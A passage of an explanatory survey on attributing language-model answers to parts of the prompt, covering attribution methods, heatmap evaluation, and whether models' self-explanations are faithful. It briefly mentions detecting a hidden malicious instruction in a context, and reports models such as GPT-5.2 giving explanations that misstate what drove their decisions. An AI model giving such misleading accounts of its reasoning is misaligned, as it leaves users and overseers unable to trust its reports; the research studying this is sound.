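ContextCite can also score a single statement within a long response by measuring its probability given the context, the question and the preceding part of the response. This can hide the context's indirect influence. If a response first says that a flight is cancelled and later recommends a hotel, the recommendation may depend mostly on the earlier sentence, so the airline's notice in the context gets a low score. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by building a graph of how the prompt and each generated piece influence later pieces, then combining the influence along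 every path back to the prompt. The problem is probably worst in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge scores by two measures. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is the fall in the log-probability of the original response after removing the $k$ highest-scoring sentences. If removing the top sentence lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.002, the drop is 4.6. A larger drop means the method found more influential sentences. The second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests all the scores together. To calculate it, they run new random ablations, predict the effect of each by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. An LDS of 1 means the scores put every ablation in the right order.

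ContextCite was tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 ablations, it matched or beat leave-one-out, similarity of meaning, and two methods that use the model's internals (attention weights and gradients). Using up to 256 ablations could improve it further. Attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each earlier token, performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini, so access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

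Llama-3-8B was better at answering questions and at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the sentences ContextCite scored highest, instead of the whole context. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

### Newer models, and facts a model already knows

ContextCite's original test models date from 2024. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller repeated the comparison with Llama-3-8B and two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. ContextCite had the highest LDS for every model on each of the same three datasets. Its scores were lower for the largest model (0.77 to 0.90) than for Llama-3-8B (0.87 to 0.97).

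ContextCite did not always find the most influential sentence. On Qwen3-8B, removing the top sentence according to AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, lowered the log-probability by 100 on the Wikipedia questions, against 62 for ContextCite's choice. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on this measure, because it picks the sentence whose removal causes the largest drop. AttriBoT did worse than ContextCite on Llama-3-8B, with a drop of 39 against 64, presumably because its shortcuts can make it less accurate. Both measures also rely on removing text, as Trinh and colleagues point out, so they favour methods that do the same.

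Their main criticism is that pages that support an answer can score near zero because the model already learned the same facts in training. To test this under controlled conditions, they trained models further on a set of cybersecurity texts and compared the rankings before and after. The rankings agreed by only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives the top places the most weight and where 1 means identical rankings.

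Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful, but a low score is correct if the score is meant to measure a page's influence on the answer rather than its support for it. They also found that users can't tell from the scores why a page scored low. When they used the scores to guess whether a passage's content came from the training texts, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A user can learn more by asking the question without any documents. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need them.

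### Scoring from text alone

ContextCite needs the probability of one exact response, which may be less than one in a billion. A user who sees only text can't estimate a probability that small by sampling, so they have to choose a feature of the output and estimate how often it appears across repeated runs. Compared with log-probabilities, this works worst for rare answers. Ten runs of each version of the prompt will most likely miss a rise from 0.1% to 1%, which log-probabilities would show clearly. Even an API that returns log-probabilities may not be enough, because ContextCite has to score a response that the user supplies. Some APIs return log-probabilities only for the few most likely next tokens, or only for text that the model has just generated.

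Users who can't see a model's token probabilities also can't use some newer methods. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that avoids the broken sentences left by deleting a word. To score a token, the method compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with the response's average probability over every token that could have stood in that token's place, weighted by how likely the model considers each one. This requires the model's full set of next-token probabilities, which are easy to get from a model running on one's own computer but generally not from a chatbot or a vendor's API.

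A user with sampled rates can still use all three scoring methods. Regression on the logit scale needs a small correction, because a feature that appears in 0 or 10 of 10 runs has an infinite logit. The usual correction is to add half a run to both the count of runs with the feature and the count without it, so 10 out of 10 becomes $\log\frac{10.5}{0.5} = 3.0$.

When no simple feature is available, some tools compare whole responses. TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) generates responses to the full prompt and to many shortened versions of it. It then measures how similar the vocabulary of each shortened prompt's response is to that of the full prompt's response, giving more weight to rarer words. A prompt word's score is the average similarity when the word is included minus the average when it is left out. The score can miss a complete reversal of the advice, because "I would book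 a table" and "I would not book a table" share almost all their words.

The evidence for TokenSHAP is also weak. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these scored lower in importance than the real words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to judge the words' importance. Assigning importance at random should produce no gap on average, but it produced one of 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be noise.

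*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduces a method called MExGen and tests different ways of converting text into a number. It compares log-probability with measures that need only text, such as BERTScore, which matches the words of two responses by meaning. MExGen can start with large segments of the prompt and then divide the important ones, and it can use either regression or a version of the Shapley value.

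Random sampling also breaks the guarantee that Shapley values add up. The calculation adds the rate for each combination of segments in some places and subtracts it in others, so the terms cancel. Naudot and colleagues show that if the program samples a new answer each time, the two numbers differ and leave a remainder. To fix this, they store the result for each combination and reuse it, which also saves calls. The scores then add up exactly, but their total is still a noisy estimate, so an exact sum doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

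Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, try to avoid repeated runs altogether. They collect prompts and responses from the model of interest and train a second, much smaller model to assign each prompt-response pair a number, the energy, which should be low for real pairs and high for mismatched ones. They then use this second model to train a third, which picks the prompt sentences most relevant to a given sentence of the response. Once trained, the third model needs no further calls to the original.

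The surrogate learns which sentences tend to go together, which Rezaee and colleagues say is not a causal relationship. They tested it on prompts that listed facts about a person and asked for a biography. They scored whether a response still implied the original sentence when the model was given only the selected facts, then subtracted the same score for when it was given only the others. With Llama-3.1-8B the difference was 0.11, compared with −0.24 for facts chosen at random and 0.13 for LIME, an older method that fits a regression to random removals. With Gemma-2-9B the figures were 0.23, −0.28 and 0.25. These results are respectable for a method that makes no calls at the time of use. But when they measured the change in log-probability instead, the surrogate scored 0.12 with Llama, while picking the facts that shared words with the sentence scored 0.73. They discount this result because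 word matching has an advantage on that measure, but it still suggests that the surrogate misses much of what affects the exact wording.

### Counting the calls

The total number of runs depends on how many different prompts the method needs and how many times the user runs each one. The table assumes a prompt with 20 segments and ten runs of every version.

| Method | Different prompts | Calls |
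| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 210 |
| Regression on 32 random ablations | 32 | 320 |
| Shapley values within a sliding window of 3 segments | 76 | 760 |
| Shapley values from 2,088 sampled subsets | 2,088 | 20,880 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | about 10.5 million |

Leave-one-out needs one more prompt than there are segments, because it includes the original. The figure of 2,088 is the default in SHAP, a widely used software library for Shapley values, which calculates it as twice the number of segments plus 2,048. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation gives the same default. It suits ordinary statistical models, which produce thousands of predictions a second, but is rarely sensible for a language model when each answer costs money. The sliding window, one of the options in llmSHAP, considers only combinations of neighbouring segments. It needs few prompts, but it would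 give the two refund instructions a score of zero, since one is near the top of the prompt and the other near the bottom.

Regression uses runs more efficiently than it appears to in the table, because each run helps to score every segment. With rates near 50%, a leave-one-out score based on ten runs of each version has a margin of error of about ±0.44, which is too wide to rank anything but the strongest instructions. The 320 regression runs give a margin of roughly ±0.2 if the user repeats 32 ablations ten times each, or about ±0.11 if the user runs 320 different ablations once each. However, regression measures a segment's effect in prompts that are missing half of their text, which is slightly different from its effect in the full prompt.

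Where those costs are still too high, *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes several ways to reduce them. In one, the user first removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the few that matter most, and then scores only the sentences inside them. For 100 sentences in ten paragraphs, this takes 11 prompts for the paragraphs and 21 for the sentences of the best two. At ten calls per prompt, that is 320 calls instead of 1,010. In the paper's tests, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed scores of its sentences. The method can still fail when two paragraphs state the same fact, because removing either one alone changes nothing and the user may discard both. The user can quickly check for this by running the shortened prompt at the end, which should produce the original answer.

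Another way to reduce computation is to score the segments with a small model instead of the large one. The small model only calculates how probable the large model's answer would be with each segment missing. The scores of Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated highly with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The half of the segments that the small model scored highest contained about 90% of the influential ones, and the user could then score that half again with the large model. Combined with reusing stored computations, which only whoever runs the model can do, these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster.

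The stand-ins in these tests came from the same family as the large model, but users of closed models often have no stand-in from the same family. Scores from one family may not apply to another, since GPT-4's word ranking agreed little with those of other models in the tests by Rauba and colleagues.

The energy-based surrogate needs 20,000 calls for training and none afterwards. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that it makes up for the training calls after 20 prompts, but they compare it with a version of LIME that makes 1,000 calls per prompt. Compared with the regression above, which makes 320, it would take 63 prompts. The surrogate also needs new training for each model and kind of task, so it could suit a company that checks thousands of similar conversations, but not a person who wants to understand one answer.

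### When an answer label outweighs the prices

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024; since revised with 2026 models) applies Shapley values to a problem in market research. Researchers have started to use language models as simulated customers, and they need to know whether the answers depend on the products or on how the question is written. In the main example, the model chooses between flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. The prompt ends with an instruction to answer with a single letter, A or B.

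Mohammadi divided the prompt into 49 pieces, mostly single words, and replaced every word with an underscore. He then restored the pieces in 1,000 random orders and recorded how each piece changed the log-odds of the answer "A", which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. For Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit, ignoring whether it favored "A" or "B". The most influential piece was the letter "B" at the end of the instruction. Across four models and three kinds of product, the facts always received less than half of the credit.

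The two other numbers Mohammadi reports for each piece are evidence that the prices affect the models' answers more than they first appear to. In the table, positive numbers favour flight A.

| Piece of the prompt | Effect when added alone | Effect lost when removed from the full prompt | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "$200" (flight A) | 0.25 | 1.88 | 0.19 |
| "5 hours" (flight A) | 0.25 | −1.94 | −0.20 |
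| "$350" (flight B) | −0.25 | 1.50 | −0.03 |
| "2 hours" (flight B) | 0.06 | −2.31 | −0.37 |
| "B." in the instruction | −4.94 | −2.00 | −1.30 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.12 | −3.06 | −0.72 |

In the middle column, which gives the leave-one-out scores, each fact shifts the answer in the sensible direction. A's low price and B's high price favour A, while A's long journey and B's short one favour B. The travel time of flight B matters more than the letter "B". When one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other, all four models chose it every time, with a probability above 90%. The Shapley values are much smaller because they average over prompts in which most words are underscores. In such prompts, a price means little, but a lone "B" strongly suggests the answer "B". The label therefore outweighs the facts on average over mostly unreadable prompts, but a researcher who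 uses the real prompt needs to know what influences the answer to that prompt.

The result also depends on how one divides the prompt. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the facts typically received 19.1% of the credit when every word counted separately and 64.7% when Mohammadi treated all the other words as one piece. Replacing the underscores with nothing or with random tokens made much less difference, and the facts' share stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%.

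In a second experiment, Mohammadi avoided unreadable prompts by using only complete questions that a researcher might have written. Mohammadi wrote ten harmless edits, such as "Option" for "Flight", and tested every combination of these edits and a $150 change in the price of flight A. In half of the 16 versions of the flight question, the price change got less credit than the ten edits combined when Muse Glimmer or Qwen 3.8 27B was answering. This is stronger evidence that wording matters than the first experiment provided. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) adapts the Shapley value to cases where a prompt writer must choose one of several alternatives, such as three different greetings.

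Even in this cleaner experiment, an edit's average effect can be small because its effects in different wordings cancel out. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds for A by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when the other nine were already in place. Its Shapley value was −0.08, which suggests that the edit had little effect. Adding "only" before the $200 price, a common sales trick, had an average effect of almost exactly zero, but it made flight A more likely in 347 of the 1,024 wordings and less likely in 429, with no change in 248.

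A segment can also affect the answer mainly by changing how the model uses the other segments. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 92% to 56%, yet that sentence received about 1% of the credit. A prompt writer who deleted the lowest-scoring segments would remove it without expecting any change.

Finding such effects requires scoring combinations of segments as well as single ones. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few combinations matter, which lets it handle inputs of about 1,000 segments, compared with about 20 for earlier methods. It predicted the model's output up to 20% more accurately than methods that score segments separately, but it needs tens of thousands of calls to the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) cuts the number of calls by a factor of ten by using the fact that when a large group of segments has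 a joint effect, smaller groups within it usually do too.

A prompt writer can test whether two suspect instructions interact by running four prompts: one with neither instruction, one with each alone, and one with both. The interaction, which Qin and colleagues measured between words, is the rate with both, minus the two rates with one, plus the rate with neither. For the refund instructions it is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and a clearly negative value like this means that the instructions duplicate each other. If both were necessary, it would be +0.8, and if their effects simply added up, it would be zero. At 20 runs per prompt, the check takes 80 calls and distinguishes these three cases, which the Shapley value scores the same.

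## Checking that an influence heatmap is right and readable

Users usually see influence scores as a heatmap, which colours each segment by its score. The darkest segments may have little to do with the answer, and even when the heatmap is right, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from the colours.

### Removing segments and putting them back

The obvious check is to remove the darkest segments and see whether the answer changes, then send only those segments and see whether the original answer returns. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) uses the standard names for these tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how often the answer changes when the darkest segments are removed, and sufficiency is how often it stays the same when only those segments remain.

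Both results depend on how many segments the user removes, so a curve is more informative. For a deletion curve, the user removes the segments one by one, highest score first, and records how often the output feature appears after each step. For an insertion curve, they start without any segments and add them in the same order. Suppose a model advises against a restaurant in 90% of runs. The prompt has four sentences of equal length, which the heatmap ranks from highest to lowest score: the user's shellfish allergy, the seafood-only menu, a rude waiter, and easy parking.

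| Sentences removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion: rate of advice against | 90% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Insertion: rate of advice against | 10% | 20% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

With a good ranking, the deletion curve leaves the original rate early and the insertion curve returns to it early. The area between the curve and the original rate summarises this in one number:

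$$A = \int_0^1 |v(N) - v(S_t)|\,dt$$

Here $v(N)$ is the rate with the full prompt, and $S_t$ is the text in the prompt after the user has removed (or added) a share $t$ of the words. The area should be large for deletion and small for insertion. In the example it is 0.68 for deletion and 0.29 for insertion, and a heatmap with the reverse ranking would swap the two numbers. ContextCite's top-$k$ drop is one point on a deletion curve.

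Both tests are worth running because each can mislead on its own. A user who only tried removing the two interchangeable refund instructions one at a time would wrongly conclude that the heatmap should have left both pale. Inserting either instruction alone would correct this mistake.

The main weakness of these tests is that heavily cut prompts are unlike normal input. Towards the end of a deletion curve, the model receives only a few fragments, and its answer may change simply because the prompt has stopped making sense. The first few steps of a curve are therefore the most trustworthy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a removal test as valid only if the model's training included inputs cut in that way, which users of chat products can't check. The rule seems too strict for removing whole sentences, since a prompt with one sentence missing usually still reads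 like a prompt, but it is fair for deleting scattered words.

Removing part of the input can also understate its influence, because the model may fill the gap from what it learned in training, as Rezaee and colleagues point out.

### CafGa

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that draws these curves beside the heatmap and lets users choose the segments themselves. Users enter a prompt and an output feature, such as "the answer contains 'no'". They split the text by word, sentence or paragraph, and can then make any phrase a separate segment. The tool removes random combinations of segments, collects ten answers to each shortened prompt and estimates Shapley values by weighted regression. In interactive use, a time limit restricts the number of samples, so the scores may be rough when there are many segments.

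In the paper's main example, GPT-4o-mini must decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, which is raw beef. The customer loves steak but wants it well done and refuses raw meat. Several other details make the restaurant seem like a good match, including the chef's past at a barbecue restaurant and the customer's taste for simplicity. The model correctly answers no.

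The user first split the text by sentence, and the two darkest sentences contained the facts needed for the decision. But the sentence about steak tartare also mentions the chef's first trip to France, so the user couldn't tell which part mattered. They then put phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" in their own segments. These phrases received high scores, and fidelity (CafGa's name for the area measure) rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

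Part of that rise probably comes from how CafGa's curves count the share of words removed. When a segment is a long sentence, removing a decisive phrase in it means removing the whole sentence. With smaller segments, the answer can flip after fewer words are removed, even if both heatmaps are equally right about the model. Boyle and colleagues also conclude that the user confirmed the model's reasoning, but the scores indicate only that the answer depended on the right phrases. To find out whether the model combined them, the user would have to test the phrases separately and together, as with the refund instructions.

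Ten people then tried the tool, six with experience in machine learning and four without. None had worked with this kind of explanation before. After watching a video, each made heatmaps for five kinds of task, ranging from questions about a short passage to finding errors in a prompt's worked examples. They rated the tool from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Four non-experts | Six experts |
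| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to use | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Easy to learn | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Helpful in understanding the model | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Would like to use it frequently | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The four non-experts found CafGa difficult but helpful. With so few people, the average rating falls by a full point if one person answers 3 instead of 7. The ratings also measure how helpful the tool felt, and Boyle and colleagues did not check whether participants could predict the model's answers better after using it.

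In a second stage, four experts looked at ten sets of three heatmaps and chose the most helpful in each. Every set had one heatmap made by a participant using CafGa, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP, another automatic method. The experts chose the CafGa heatmap in 64% of the comparisons, the MExGen heatmap in 28% and the PartitionSHAP heatmap in 8%.

These percentages are consistent with 23 wins in 36 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from 48% to 80%, well above the one in three expected by chance. But four people made all the choices, and each person's taste affects every choice they make. A sign-flip test that counts each judge as one observation can't produce a p-value below 2/16, or 12.5%, even when all four agree. So the study can't establish that people in general would prefer heatmaps made with CafGa.

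The judges also had no independent way of knowing what had driven each answer, so their choices are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. More plausible highlights can be less faithful. Sun and colleagues compared highlights of single words with highlights of linked phrases in two older models, BERT and BART. The linked phrases agreed better with the passages that people had marked as important, but removing them changed the model's answer less often than removing the top-scoring words.

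### Comparing a heatmap with random highlights

Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that their check is partly circular, because CafGa's scores also come from removing text. Removing almost any large part of a prompt also does some damage to the answer, so a heatmap should at least do better than random highlights.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make that comparison. They keep only the highlighted words and calculate how much of the model's original score survives:

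$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{highlighted words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size, and the highlight's win rate is the share that it beats. In their example, a model rates the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no review. The two words therefore retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the original signal. These words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%.

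The result depends on what happens to the other words. Replacing them with words from other reviews changes the input to "gorgeous a seductive an", which the model scores at 0.61. With the same highlight, retention falls to 39% and the win rate to 68%.

Basu and Chakraborty ran both versions on seven small open models and four English tasks, with highlights from attention weights and from gradients. When they deleted the other words, the highlights did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations. Most of these were gradient highlights, which gave the top scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Switching from deletion to replacement changed whether attention highlights did better or worse than random ones in 5 of 28 combinations. The gap was largest when Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, with a win rate of 86.4% for deletion and 42.6% for replacement.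 For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, both versions gave about 77%, which is much stronger evidence that the highlights were right.

A high raw score can be almost meaningless without the random comparison. Basu and Chakraborty also scored the written reasoning steps of ten models they accessed through APIs. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 out of 1, but random choices did at least as well in 81% of comparisons.

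A user who sees only text can use this method too. For a prompt with 20 segments, they could remove the three darkest on the heatmap and record how often the answer still appears, then do the same for 19 random sets of three. If removing the darkest three changes the rate more than removing any of the random sets, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%. At ten runs per version, this takes about 200 calls.

When comparing two heatmaps, the user should remove the same amount of text for each. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that some common measures favour methods with high average scores, because higher scores make the test keep more words. Once they equalised the expected amount of text kept, no method was consistently best at sufficiency on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. How well a heatmap does can also depend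 on the test. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), the ranking beat random orderings for 91% of the tested outputs when text was deleted but only 78% when it was inserted.

### Contexts where the right answer is known

All these tests infer what a model used from how its output changes when the prompt is damaged. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, instead set up cases where they knew in advance which text a heatmap should highlight. They first asked a model a question without any context. For example, they asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and the model answered "Newport". Then they added a passage that places the club in Ankara. If the model changes its answer to "Ankara", it must have taken this from the passage, so a good heatmap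 should highlight the passage. Other versions used an irrelevant passage, or two passages that named different cities.

The researchers tested four methods on five open models with at most 7 billion parameters. Feature ablation, the closest to what a black-box user can do, replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures the change in the model's score for the answer. Integrated gradients, attention weights and the researchers' own method, MechLight, all need access to the model's internals. MechLight finds the attention component that contributes most to the answer and highlights the text that component draws on.

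MechLight did best overall and feature ablation came second, though feature ablation's results varied widely between models and datasets. Even these two methods revealed rather little. When a single passage contradicted the model's memory, the top five scores from feature ablation typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty over whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. The top five from MechLight removed about 17%, and those from integrated gradients and attention removed about 9%.

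Every method became less accurate as the context grew, and the long contexts were only about a paragraph. With two passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias. The researchers also read 200 cases where the model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer was missing from the top five highlights. The highlights often fell on words such as "The", on names near the answer, or on the question itself.

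A heatmap can pass a removal test and still be of little use for the question the user cares about. For Qwen2.5-7B with one contradictory passage, attention highlights scored highest of the four methods on comprehensiveness, a removal test, on both datasets for which Sun and colleagues report it. Yet attention was among the worst methods at showing whether a model had used the passage.

The models in this study are small, and the answers are short facts. Scoring whole sentences or passages would probably work better than blanking out single tokens. Users can run a similar test on their own tool by planting a fact the model could not have known, such as an odd closing time for a restaurant, and asking about it. If the model repeats the planted time, the sentence containing it should be among the darkest. If it isn't, that is a good reason to stop using the tool, though a tool that passes may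 still fail on harder questions.

### How people misread the colours

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people understand a heatmap as its makers intend. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short review sentences, with the words in different shades of red, and were asked how important one of the words had been to the model. The shades were random, so a word's score was unrelated to its length or meaning.

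Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words cover a larger coloured area. The same shade seemed less important in a longer sentence. Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what should matter. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would be important. This habit is a problem when checking a model, because a heatmap ought to reveal odd influences.

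The effect of word length appeared again in a German study with 25 people and in a third study with 60 people, which used real influence scores. The effect of a word's emotional meaning did not reappear in the third study. Schuff and colleagues also tried replacing the coloured background with a bar above each word, which eliminated the effect of word length but left most of the other distortions.

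A word's neighbours also affect how important it looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar study with 100 people and Wikipedia sentences. With random colours, a dark "New" could make "York" look more important, because people read the two words as a unit. A dark neighbour from outside the phrase made a word look less important by contrast. With real influence scores the pattern changed, and the word on the right had more effect within a phrase. It is fairly safe to say that neighbours matter, but the direction of their effect is harder to predict.

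Jacovi and colleagues question whether heatmaps should show scores for single words. Colouring whole phrases or sentences would avoid splitting "New York". But neither study tested whether people read such heatmaps more accurately. A long sentence might also look important merely because it covers more of the screen.

### Written summaries of heatmaps

A second model can also describe the heatmap in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that does this. ELIA shows how the small open model OLMo-2 7B arrived at an answer, using one page of heatmaps and two pages about the model's internal workings. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes a summary from an image of the heatmap and a list of the strongest scores. ELIA then splits the summary into separate claims and checks each against the data.

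For the three heatmap methods, 87% to 92% of the claims passed, and 23 of 204 failed in total. The check is also easy to pass. One summary explained that the word "The" had set a formal tone, and this claim passed because the word's average score was above a threshold. The score may be correct, but it can't show that tone had anything to do with the word's influence. A fluent summary can therefore give reasons that aren't in the heatmap.

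Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates. The median rating for the heatmap's ease of use was 3 out of 5, the lowest rating in the study, and students described heatmaps as confusing in interviews. On multiple-choice questions about all three pages, novices averaged 95%, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the summaries helped beginners catch up.

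The study can't support that conclusion, because every student saw the summaries. Without a group that saw only the heatmaps, we can't tell whether the summaries helped or the questions were easy, though scores this close to 100% suggest the questions were easy. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not significant, but with 18 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Students also often relied on the person running the session for context.

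For a black-box tool, a safer summary would report only the measured effect of removing part of the prompt, such as "Without the sentence about raw meat, the model said no in 2 of 10 runs instead of 10 of 10." It includes no claim about why the answers changed, and the user can check it by rerunning both prompts.

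## Asking the model what influenced its answer

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model why it answered as it did, which requires no tool. The reply, called a self-explanation, is usually easier to read than a heatmap. But it comes from the system whose answer is in question, so the user needs another way to check whether it is true.

A user can ask in three ways. After a model advises against a restaurant, the user can ask what the advice was based on. They can ask it to predict the effect of an edit, such as whether it would still advise against the restaurant if nobody had an allergy. Or they can have it write out its reasoning before it answers. Of the three responses, only the reasoning can affect the answer, because it is already in the model's context when the model produces the answer.

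### Explaining an answer already given

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that asking a model to explain its answer afterwards can't reveal how it produced that answer. The model generates the explanation in a new run, again by predicting one token after another. To describe how the answer came about, it would have to consult the weights, activations or training data that produced it, which Sarkar holds it can't do. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe, and wants products to display a disclaimer with them. They can still help users judge an answer by giving arguments for and against it.

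The argument has two weak points. First, when the model explains its answer later in the same conversation, it has the prompt and the answer in its context, and many of the intermediate values behind the answer are still available to it. Whether it uses them well has to be tested by experiment. Second, an explanation can be correct without any record of the process that produced the answer. Someone who never eats raw meat can correctly give that as their reason for turning down a steak tartare restaurant without knowing what their neurons did.

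Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations help a reader predict what the model will do next. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model saw the case, the decision and a similar case, which in most of the datasets was a real one that differed in one or two details. It predicted the first model's decision on the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ is the accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ the accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

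$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

If explanations raise the accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of the 30 points still available, a gain of 0.30. All 18 models had a positive gain, from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations written by a different model that had made the same decision helped less, even when that model was stronger. The explanations therefore contain some information specific to the model that wrote them, which is hard to reconcile with Sarkar's claim that they reflect nothing of the process.

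Even with the best explanations, however, about two thirds of the errors remained, and some explanations made the predictions worse. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five models used as predictors got the similar case wrong after reading it. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

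In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, so the men died both times. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered. Each model answered each case only once, so random variation may explain some of these contradictions, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

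Most of the failures don't look like attempts to hide a bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, they gave misleading explanations more often after a change to the person's education or occupation than after a change to their sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the models struggle to describe how they use the details most relevant to the task.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

A prediction about an edit is easier to check, because one can make the edit and see whether the prediction was right. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark based on this idea, with nine types of question. The paper defines self-modeling as a model's ability to answer questions about its own behaviour, however it arrives at the answers.

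| What the model has to report | How the researchers measure the truth |
| --- | --- |
| Whether an edit would change its answer | Compare the most common answers to the original and edited prompts |
| How likely an edit is to change its answer | Pair runs of the two prompts and count how often the answers differ |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | Run all three edited prompts |
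| Which of three prompt components matters most | Remove each component in turn and rerun |
| An edit that would change its answer | Run the edited prompt it wrote |
| Its full output for a given prompt | Run that prompt and compare the texts |
| How likely it is to answer correctly | Run the question and mark the answers |
| How often a feature will appear in its output | Run the prompt and count |
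| How confident it said it was in an earlier answer | Look up what it said |

The prompts come from four existing test sets on school mathematics, coding, harmful requests and social stereotypes. A typical edit is a false hint added to a mathematics problem or an instruction to reply in a certain format.

For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, a report scores 1 if it matches the measured behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For probabilities, the score is $1-(r-g)^2$, where $r$ is the reported probability and $g$ is the measured rate. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 reported a 0.92 probability that its code for a small programming task would call one of a list of built-in functions. The code did so in one of five runs, which gives a score of $1 - 0.72^2 = 0.48$.

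These scores can mislead. If edits change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, it can score 0.95 by always replying "no". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which knows how the model behaves overall but nothing about the case at hand:

$$\text{skill} = s - b$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $b$ is the score of the best constant answer. A skill of 0 means the model did no better than the constant answer, and the maximum is 1.

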